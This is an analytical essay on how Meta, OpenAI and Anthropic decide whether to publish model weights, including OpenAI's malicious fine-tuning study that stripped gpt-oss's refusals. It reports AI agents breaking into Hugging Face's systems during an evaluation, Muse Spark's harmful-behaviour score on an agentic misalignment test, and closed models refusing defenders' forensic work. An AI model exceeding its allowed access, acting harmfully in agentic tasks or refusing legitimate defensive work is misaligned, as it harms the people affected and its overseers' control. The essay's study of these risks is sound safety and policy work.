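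This is a change from 2025, when Meta called an outcome net new if nobody could achieve it "with existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' models. Its hacking scenarios compared costs with black-market prices, which fall as criminals get better AI. Meta also defined unique enablement in terms of "this particular model", so a second model of equal ability would always be an alternative.

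Like any fixed baseline, this one accounts for small additions that accumulate, but it might also lead Meta to withhold a model that adds nothing to what people can already download from a Chinese company.

Two details make the baseline less firm than this suggests. Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta itself is developing, so a world "absent Frontier AI" could, read literally, still contain rivals' models, though this is probably a drafting accident. The second detail, which is harder to dismiss, is that the framework's uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A tester making this comparison would be measuring something close to marginal risk.

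Meta appears to have used the stricter baseline for its first Muse model. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares the model with three unnamed open models on the bottlenecks a person would face in carrying out a chemical or biological attack.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

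The best open model scored higher than Muse Spark on one test of dangerous skills and equalled it on another. Someone applying the marginal risk test with public models as the baseline could have concluded that Muse Spark added little risk. Meta still rated it as likely to be high risk before safeguards.

### From "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

The measures attached to the levels sound much more permissive in the second version. "Mitigations" is Meta's word for safeguards.

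| Level | What put a model there in 2025 | Measure in 2025 | What puts a model there in 2026 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and safeguards could not prevent that | "Stop development" | Developing it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one despite safeguards | "Develop with Mitigations" |
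| High | It gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | "Do not release" | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift | "Release" | It could not substantially contribute to any scenario | "Deploy" |

Meta did change "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" for models rated "high", and it lists the change openly in the framework's change log. The change makes less practical difference than it might appear to. In 2025 Meta also told its staff to use safeguards to bring a high-rated model down to moderate, and a moderate model could be released. Both versions therefore allow Meta to release a dangerous model after adding safeguards, but the default has changed from barring release until the risk is reduced to permitting it on the condition that mitigations are in place.

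The wording for the "critical" level has softened more. The 2025 version required developers to pause while they investigated and not to resume until they had found adequate safeguards. The current version allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase that leaves much to the judgment of the people applying it.

In other respects, the new version is stricter. A model now reaches the critical threshold if its continued development could make a substantial contribution to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to be irreplaceable. Meta added loss of control as a risk area. The network in the first hacking scenario used to have the best available protection and now has typical protection, so a weaker model could break into it. The framework also covers more models. In 2025 its glossary defined frontier models as those that exceeded the most advanced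 ones, so a model slightly behind the leaders could have escaped the rules. Now a model qualifies if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a risk area, or if Meta used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.

Meta also removed its 2025 statement that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The 2026 text still praises the benefits of sharing weights, but only where sharing is consistent with the framework's processes.

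### Muse Spark

Meta used the new version for Muse Spark, which it released on 8 April 2026, one day after the date on the framework, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. The model ran the company's assistant, Meta AI, and people could not download it. The preparedness report is dated 28 April, so the detailed evidence came almost three weeks after the launch.

Meta judged that Muse Spark would probably be high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, because its testers could not rule out that public deployment would materially help someone cause one of the listed catastrophes. It rated the model's hacking risk moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of challenges on a standard hacking benchmark in single attempts, compared with 93.0 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In a harder test, Muse Spark solved none of the longer scenarios.

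Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over time for signs of a serious attacker. With these safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. That rating applied to use within Meta AI and would not apply to a downloaded model, because the detection systems and monitoring work only while Meta can see what users do.

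Muse Spark's system refused 98.0 per cent of the BioTIER requests, far above the framework's 80 per cent, but testers measured this on the deployed system, so the result is better evidence about the service than about the weights. In a separate, more general test, attackers who adapted their approach over several turns got prohibited content from Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent for Opus 4.6. Muse Spark narrowly passed one of the loss-of-control tests, Agentic Misalignment, scoring 47.7 per cent against Meta's illustrative limit of 50 per cent for harmful behaviour. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored zero.

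In its 9 July evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) could no longer rule out a high risk rating for hacking either. With safeguards in place, it again rated the risk moderate or lower in every area, and it released the model.

### The return to open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already begun to qualify his support for open models. In 2024 he wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", according to Fortune (2025). He was more cautious in a public letter in July 2025. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* reported that he called AI safety critical and suggested that Meta would be thoughtful about what it made open source. Meta's launch of Muse Spark as a closed model was consistent with that caution.

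The emphasis changed again in August 2026, when Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* argued that safety rests on a balance of power and that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human abilities, should not be restricted to a few institutions. He called open-source models a "positive and important force" against centralisation, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

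The framework's levels cover what a criminal or an uncontrolled model might do, but not what might happen if one company or government controlled the best models. Meta can consider benefits when it decides on a release, though it gives no method for weighing them against a catastrophe. The argument is also stronger for wide access than for published weights, because many people can use AI through a free hosted service while the company that runs it keeps control. But anyone who thinks that control is itself the danger has a reason to want downloadable weights.

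Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta opened the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, at the same time as the essay, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them. Under the April framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk made that decision, with general oversight from the board of directors.

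Meta kept the promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of the weights. The title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the machine-learning software project PyTorch, confirms that this was the promised model.

To justify the release on safety grounds, Meta said that it had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model had met the release thresholds in its framework. Meta left detailed results to a separate document and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement did not mention the board's review.

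The first ground is weak by Meta's own standard, because further training can undo safety training. Meta encouraged users to customise the model, and PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning it on the same day. Most users have harmless aims, but an attacker can use the same tools.

The second ground could be strong, depending on the results behind it. Meta had been unable to rule out a high rating in two areas for version 1.1, an earlier model in the same series as version 1.2. Under the April rules, either version 1.2 had to be rated moderate even after deliberate training in dangerous subjects, or its safeguards had to hold against people who trained it further. Meta did not specify in its announcement which condition the model met. The announcement also uses a new name for the rules, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the company may have applied a later version than April's.

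A late report matters more for this release than it did in April, when Meta could still have changed the hosted service if the report had revealed a problem. The model's size also offers little protection. A model with 816 billion parameters would once have needed a commercial data centre, but Meta says this one runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

In the autumn of 2026, Meta sold access to its newest models and published the weights of an older one. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without saying whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October, three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched its most capable models yet and offered them through its own services, as it announced in *Muse Wonder* (2026). The April framework contains no rule that makes release depend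 on a model's age.

An easier defence of the release is that Muse Spark Open probably added little marginal risk over the best model already public. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He judged that even with those two, American open models remained behind the Chinese ones. Meta did not make the marginal risk argument in its announcement, and its April framework gives it little weight.

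## Capability after hostile fine-tuning: OpenAI's threshold

When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it did not show how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. OpenAI had published such evidence for its own open models 14 months earlier, describing in detail how it trained them towards dangerous skills and what it found. Both companies do this kind of training before rating a candidate for open release. Under a rule similar to Meta's, OpenAI will not deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until safeguards have reduced the risk.

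### High and Critical

The rule comes from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It concerns "severe harm", by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
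|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
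| Improving AI | Helps as much as a good mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

OpenAI's biology threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Like Meta's baseline without advanced AI, this one does not rise as other companies release better models.

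Before OpenAI deploys a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development. Only the protection against theft applies to a model rated High in AI self-improvement. At Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it never deploys the model, and it must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse the decision.

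In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but the existing thresholds stayed in use that autumn. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, applies the April 2025 definition of Critical for hacking, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still covers the same three categories and two levels.

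### Where weights come in

OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for publishing weights. Under the framework, testers should match their methods to the access that attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Releasing an existing model's weights counts as a significant change in deployment, so approval to host a model does not cover publishing it, and a new assessment is called for if the old one no longer fits.

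The third is in a list of possible safeguards. OpenAI might give different users different kinds of access, including "releasing weights". It could then give the weights to a few trusted customers, much as Özcan and colleagues propose for approved researchers.

Together with the rest of the framework, these passages come close to barring the public release of any model that reaches High, although OpenAI does not call this a bar. The company lists three ways to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm: the model resists their attempts to extract dangerous help, the company catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. As under Meta's rule, once anyone can download the model, the only safeguard left is keeping dangerous knowledge out of it, by filtering its training data or erasing the knowledge afterwards, and OpenAI's own results for filtering were discouraging.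 The protection against theft would also be pointless if anyone could download the model legally.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The framework also has a clause for the case in which another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

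- The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The first condition is a marginal risk test that includes the rival's model in the baseline. OpenAI thus judges whether a model is dangerous against a fixed 2021 baseline, but may decide what to do about it by comparing it with models now on the market. A rival's release can therefore make a High model easier to release without changing its High classification.

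The third condition is harder to meet with open weights than with a hosted service. If a foreign company published a model that gave novices real help with biological weapons, and OpenAI wanted to publish one of equal ability, OpenAI would have to show that its model was harder to retrain for harm or lacked knowledge the other model had. Better refusals would hardly count as more protective. A hosted service meets the condition easily, because monitoring alone makes it more protective than a download. The clause is therefore more useful to OpenAI for selling access to a dangerous model than for releasing its weights.

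### Three questions about gpt-oss

OpenAI had to apply the framework to open weights within four months of publishing it. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI answered three questions about the larger model.

| Question | Version tested | Compared with | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model reach High as trained? | The default model | OpenAI's internal thresholds | No |
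| Could an attacker bring it to High? | Versions that OpenAI fine-tuned for harm | The same thresholds | No, for biology and chemistry or for hacking |
| Would release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models? | The model before and after that fine-tuning | Three Chinese open models | No |

The second question is decisive under the framework because it tests the most dangerous version of the model an attacker could plausibly make. The third goes beyond the framework, which requires no special safeguards for a model below High, even if it is the best open model in biology. OpenAI did not say what it would have done if the answer to the third question had been yes, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was another requirement for release or only supporting evidence.

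### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, describe the attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and call it malicious fine-tuning. They argued that developers of earlier open models had tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests, and that this reveals little about what an attacker could turn the model into.

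OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could collect specialised data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This description fits a wealthy criminal group or a modest state programme better than a lone amateur.

Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI had used the same system to train its own reasoning models.

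1. **Removing refusals.** The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science benchmark.
2. **Biology.** They trained the model to search the web while reasoning, and gave it biology and chemistry questions from public and internal collections. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They added this exercise because early tests had shown that finding faults in protocols was the skill in which the model trailed experts most.
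3. **Hacking.** They gave the model a command line, standard hacking tools and a web browser, and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player has to break into a prepared system or program to find a hidden code. To stop it from looking up the answers, they blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and the closed model was o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to simulate the access a user with a very good jailbreak would have.

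### Biology: near the experts on paper

Hostile training increased the model's capability most in biology. One test consists of long questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after hostile training it scored above the human experts, who got about 20 per cent. OpenAI also compared the models with human experts on four other tests.

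| Test | Human mark | Where the AI models scored |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40 per cent, the average | Above it |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63 per cent for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80 per cent for the experts' consensus | Above the first, not above the second |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42 per cent, the median expert | Below it |
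| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4 per cent, an expert at the 80th percentile | Below it |

The models knew a lot but were worse than specialists at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues studied a near-final version of gpt-oss. After hostile fine-tuning, it beat o3 by one point on the test of unwritten knowledge and did worse on the other internal tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the hostile version roughly matched o3 on these, and it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

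That last result could have made the answer to the third question yes. But Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still working, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It found them competitive with the hostilely fine-tuned gpt-oss, and no open model was consistently the best. A few weeks of Chinese releases had helped turn a small lead into no clear lead. The finding was true when OpenAI published the weights, but it depended on which other open models were out by then as well as on gpt-oss itself.

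Wallace and colleagues report that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. Because removing refusals is relatively easy, an attacker could probably get much of the benefit with far less than a budget of millions.

Their results also cast doubt on data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology collections in the open model's training data to about half their size and filtered out hazardous material. The team then took o4-mini, a closed model that had seen the full collections, and trained it in the same way to stop refusing requests. It scored about the same as the open model in biology, as it did on general benchmarks. The researchers concluded that filtering had not been an easy way to reduce the risk. They added that if the missing data made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by restoring it. But this also means that filtering had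 removed little that would help an attacker, and it is one of the few safeguards that can still work after the weights are downloaded.

### Hacking: little to gain

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, raising its professional capture-the-flag scores slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI found that the hostile version scored three percentage points below o3 when each model had 12 attempts at every challenge. It also tested the models on five longer exercises in simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. Every model scored zero without help.

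Wallace and colleagues give three reasons. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Web search helped in only 4 per cent of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the original training had already targeted, such as managing time badly, giving up on a promising approach too soon or misusing tools.

They also tried having the model imitate successful solutions, and tried several ways of picking the best of many attempts, but none of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Meta also uses 75 per cent as its trigger for further testing, but the model must reach it within ten attempts and on a different set of challenges. A well-funded attacker could make 367 attempts against a copy of some software on a private machine,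 but that many failures against a live company network would probably raise an alarm.

### What the study leaves out

The researchers did not fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement because they thought its capability there was far from the High threshold. They also left out the smaller gpt-oss-20b because they judged it less capable. Both choices seem reasonable, but other omissions matter more.

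Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's answer to the third question. The study also cannot show whether a rival such as DeepSeek's model would have reached High after the same training.

OpenAI's attack may have been weaker than what a real attacker could do. The training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic, and the team did not try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to get results out of a model. It cannot tighten the safeguards on gpt-oss if later tests find greater risk.

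The tests were also mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A written question about a failed experiment does not test whether a novice could keep cells alive, handle a virus or avoid contaminating a sample, so the scores might overstate the danger. They might also overstate it because the model is unreliable. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b without web access gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the questions on a test of simple facts, and a novice would struggle to notice such mistakes. However, no test measured how much further a novice gets with the model than without it, which is what the High threshold for biology concerns.

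The argument also relies on OpenAI's earlier rating of o3 as below High. The team found gpt-oss generally no more capable than o3, but if that rating was wrong, the comparison does little to show that gpt-oss is also below High.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's second question guards against this accumulation as long as the threshold stays fixed, because a model that reached High after hostile training would fail no matter how many other models were equally capable.

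### What METR checked

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published its account in October 2025.

OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It sent METR an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. METR therefore examined the method on o4-mini, and OpenAI then used the revised method on gpt-oss. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release its weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR removed one reference to the earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

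METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published protocols, because much depended on it. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests in which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

OpenAI made these changes, among others:

- It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models, and ran all of them again.
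- It added the training exercise with deliberately faulty protocols.
- It spelled out the attacker's assumed skills, data and budget.
- It separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability.
- It plotted how performance changed with more attempts.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they called highly urgent. It turned down a proposal that every test use a stronger method of choosing among several attempts, because it expected little gain. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because that test measured something the others missed.

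The remaining disagreement was over METR's recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model must beat. OpenAI replied that it made a "holistic" judgement, and later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them. METR classed this recommendation as only partly addressed and the other five urgent ones as implemented.

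This weakens the public case for the release. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below specialists on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting and above them on others, but they cannot check whether those results put a model below High, and have to trust OpenAI on this most important step.

### One researcher's estimate of the cost

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that OpenAI's tests had ruled out High capability. Greenblatt guessed there was about a 25 per cent chance that people would look back on gpt-oss as having met the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and a 35 per cent chance for o3. If o3 may itself have met the threshold, OpenAI's comparison with it is weaker evidence that gpt-oss did not.

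Greenblatt also estimated that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths through bioterrorism in expectation, which is an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills two million people gives this figure, as does a one-in-ten chance of one that kills 20,000. Greenblatt thought the number would be higher if no other developer were publishing comparable models.

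Despite this, Greenblatt tentatively supported the release, expecting it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the longer term. One benefit was that safety researchers, including those at Redwood, could study the weights. Greenblatt also praised OpenAI for bringing in outside experts, and accepted that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open models. But Greenblatt objected that OpenAI had addressed how the model's risk compared with that of its rivals, when the overall level of risk matters more.

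These are one researcher's guesses. Nobody can check the 25 per cent figure against OpenAI's definition of High while the detailed thresholds remain private, and the estimate of deaths depends on judgements about terrorists as well as about models. Greenblatt put the chance that the data filter had made a big difference at 40 per cent. Still, the estimate shows that a model rated below High can, by a reasonable person's estimate, cause thousands of deaths in expectation, and that the same person may support publishing it anyway.

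### The models that stayed on OpenAI's servers

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating one of its hosted models as High capability. Its later models have reached that level in more than one area.

| Model | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | High in hacking |
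| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High in biology and chemistry, and in hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in hacking |

In some of these cases, including ChatGPT agent and later gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI said only that it had decided to treat the model as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking, although a more specialised model had reached that level in February. The ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are perhaps the most significant, because they cover Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models, as well as the flagship, Sol. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

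To publish the weights of any of these models, OpenAI would need safeguards that still worked after a download. Most of the safeguards it describes for Astra would not. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, and it refused 91.5 per cent of those in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But hostile fine-tuning cut gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero. OpenAI also uses separate programs to watch for misuse, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and opened the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, but these measures all require a server that it controls.

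Astra also shows that OpenAI treats a Critical rating as a reason to delay release and tighten controls, not as a ban on release. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

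Part of that control guards against the model's own actions. Before Astra's release, AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's response included monitors that read Astra's reasoning and stop unauthorised actions. People running a downloaded copy would have to supply their own monitors, and some would not.

OpenAI was still launching new models as hosted services in the autumn of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which it announced on 29 September. But it does not oppose open weights in principle, and it signed the July 2026 letter defending them. Its framework leaves room for releasing the weights of models that stay below its High capability threshold after hostile fine-tuning. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses such a model, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become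 much more capable.

That room will shrink as cheap models improve, unless OpenAI uses its clause on rivals. The clause may already be relevant, because GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close in its attacks on Firefox to meeting the part of the High threshold on finding and exploiting important flaws. OpenAI justified Astra's release by its safeguards, not by what rivals had published. An open release at High would be harder to justify that way, because few safeguards would remain.

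## Testing every capable model, open or closed: Anthropic and the July 2026 letter

Meta's and OpenAI's rules cover only their own models, so they can't stop anyone else from publishing a dangerous one. In July 2026 the debate in the United States turned to rules that would bind every developer. People often treated two separate questions as one: whether governments should restrict open-weight models as a category, and whether a particular model, open or closed, should have to pass a safety test before release.

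A law banning open-weight models would differ from one that let developers release a highly capable model, open or closed, only after it passed a test for dangerous abilities.

| Model | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model that translates recipes | Forbidden | Exempt |
| A hosted model that might help someone make a virus | Allowed | Must pass the test |
| An open model that might do the same | Forbidden | Must pass the test |

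A person can consistently support either law and oppose the other. Anthropic asked for something like Law B, and its critics accused it of wanting Law A.

### Eleven days in July

The dispute began with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, independent evaluators placed K3 near Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, and shares in American AI companies fell. By 20 July, Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) described a revived push for a ban, while ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) described milder plans to discourage American companies from using the models.

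Either measure would have depended on a model's country of origin, which is not a factor in either invented law. But most of the leading open models were Chinese, so companies that relied on them defended open weights in general.

On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, asked the Trump administration not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Two days later 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so that weekend. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

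Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. Moonshot published K3's weights the same day. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes, 24 times as much as OpenAI's larger open model, so few people can run K3 at home. But Willison (2026) found seven providers already selling access to it, most at Moonshot's own price.

### Claim by claim

Both texts also discuss distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company can use it to catch up cheaply with a closed model.

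| Point | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Control after release | Developers lose it, and altered copies are hard to trace or reverse | Agrees, and adds that guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply |
| A ban on open weights | The wrong response to the risk | Agrees |
| Economic value | Open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control | Agrees, but on competition only "for some use cases" |
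| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Access may well help attackers more, above all in biology |
| Safeguards | Wide scrutiny helps people find flaws and build protections | It doesn't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Testing | Openness allows rigorous evaluation | All sufficiently capable models should go through mandatory tests |
| Distillation | A normal technique, so the law should target only unlawful uses | Crack down on industrial-scale operations |
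| Computing power | Give startups and researchers more of it | Sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China |

Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI and use its lead for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little bearing on that fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second concern, which open weights do affect, is misuse and models with serious alignment problems (aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend).

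The signatories did not say whether they would accept a mandatory test. They opposed "premature restrictions on open models" without defining "premature", and they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Signatories could therefore disagree about whether this wording leaves room for a test of the most capable models.

If the second reading is right, the two sides disagree about when regulators should act. The signatories would have them wait for evidence of harm, while Amodei would have testers look for danger before release. The academics' marginal risk test and tiered scheme differ on the same point. Waiting is risky with open weights because nobody can withdraw the model once someone has demonstrated the harm. Testing first also has a drawback, since each false alarm deprives the public of a useful model.

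### Attackers, defenders and viruses

The best evidence for the signatories' claim about defenders came from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI disclosed three days before the letter came out. According to ComplexDiscovery, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the forensic data.

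This incident shows that a defender can need a model that nobody else controls. But it is a single case, and the obstacle was a refusal, which a closed developer could remove for defenders it has vetted. Vetting takes time, though, and a company may not have completed it when it is attacked.

Amodei's doubts are strongest about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

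Some invented figures make the asymmetry clearer. Suppose attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, and

exposure = time defenders need − time attackers need

Attackers need two days to exploit a software flaw and defenders need ten to write and install a fix, which leaves eight days of exposure. With a virus, attackers need six months and defenders need 24 to develop a vaccine and give it to enough people, which leaves 18 months of exposure. If the developer withholds the weights and gives defenders the model five months early, about as long as open models lag behind closed ones, the software exposure disappears, but the biological exposure only shrinks to 13 months.

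Equal access therefore helps defenders only if a model can speed up the slow part of their work. In biology, much of the slow part is manufacturing and distribution. The same figures also show that withholding weights for a few months does little to protect against a virus unless defenders take other measures in the meantime.

The argument assumes a model good enough to get an attacker through the laboratory work. It was doubtful that gpt-oss was that good in 2025, but this is less doubtful for the closed models that OpenAI rates High in biology. Amodei thought it at least as likely that access helps attackers more, and wanted rigorous testing before release to answer the question.

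### A test that only closed models can pass

Critics replied that mandatory testing would amount to a ban. The developer Xe Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, listed testing among the claims to dispute and argued that calling for a de facto ban is calling for a ban. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charged that the company wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

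A sound argument supports the charge. A rule that sets the same limit for open and closed models can, in practice, stop only the open release. In the invented hacking test, 12 novices in 100 succeeded when the new model's safeguards were working, and 55 succeeded after hostile fine-tuning. Suppose officials apply a limit of 20 in 100 to every developer. A company that hosts the model passes with 12, provided its safeguards hold, but a company that wants to publish the weights of the same model fails with 55.

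Amodei left open details that determine how far this amounts to a ban. He named what testers should look for (hacking, biological and alignment risks) but did not say at what level a model becomes "sufficiently capable". The rule would cover most good open models if that level is low, but only a handful if it is high. He also did not specify a baseline, a passing score or whether testers should fine-tune an open model before judging it. He favourably described recent industry proposals that would fully exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Anthropic has also proposed a regulator to screen advanced models before release, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

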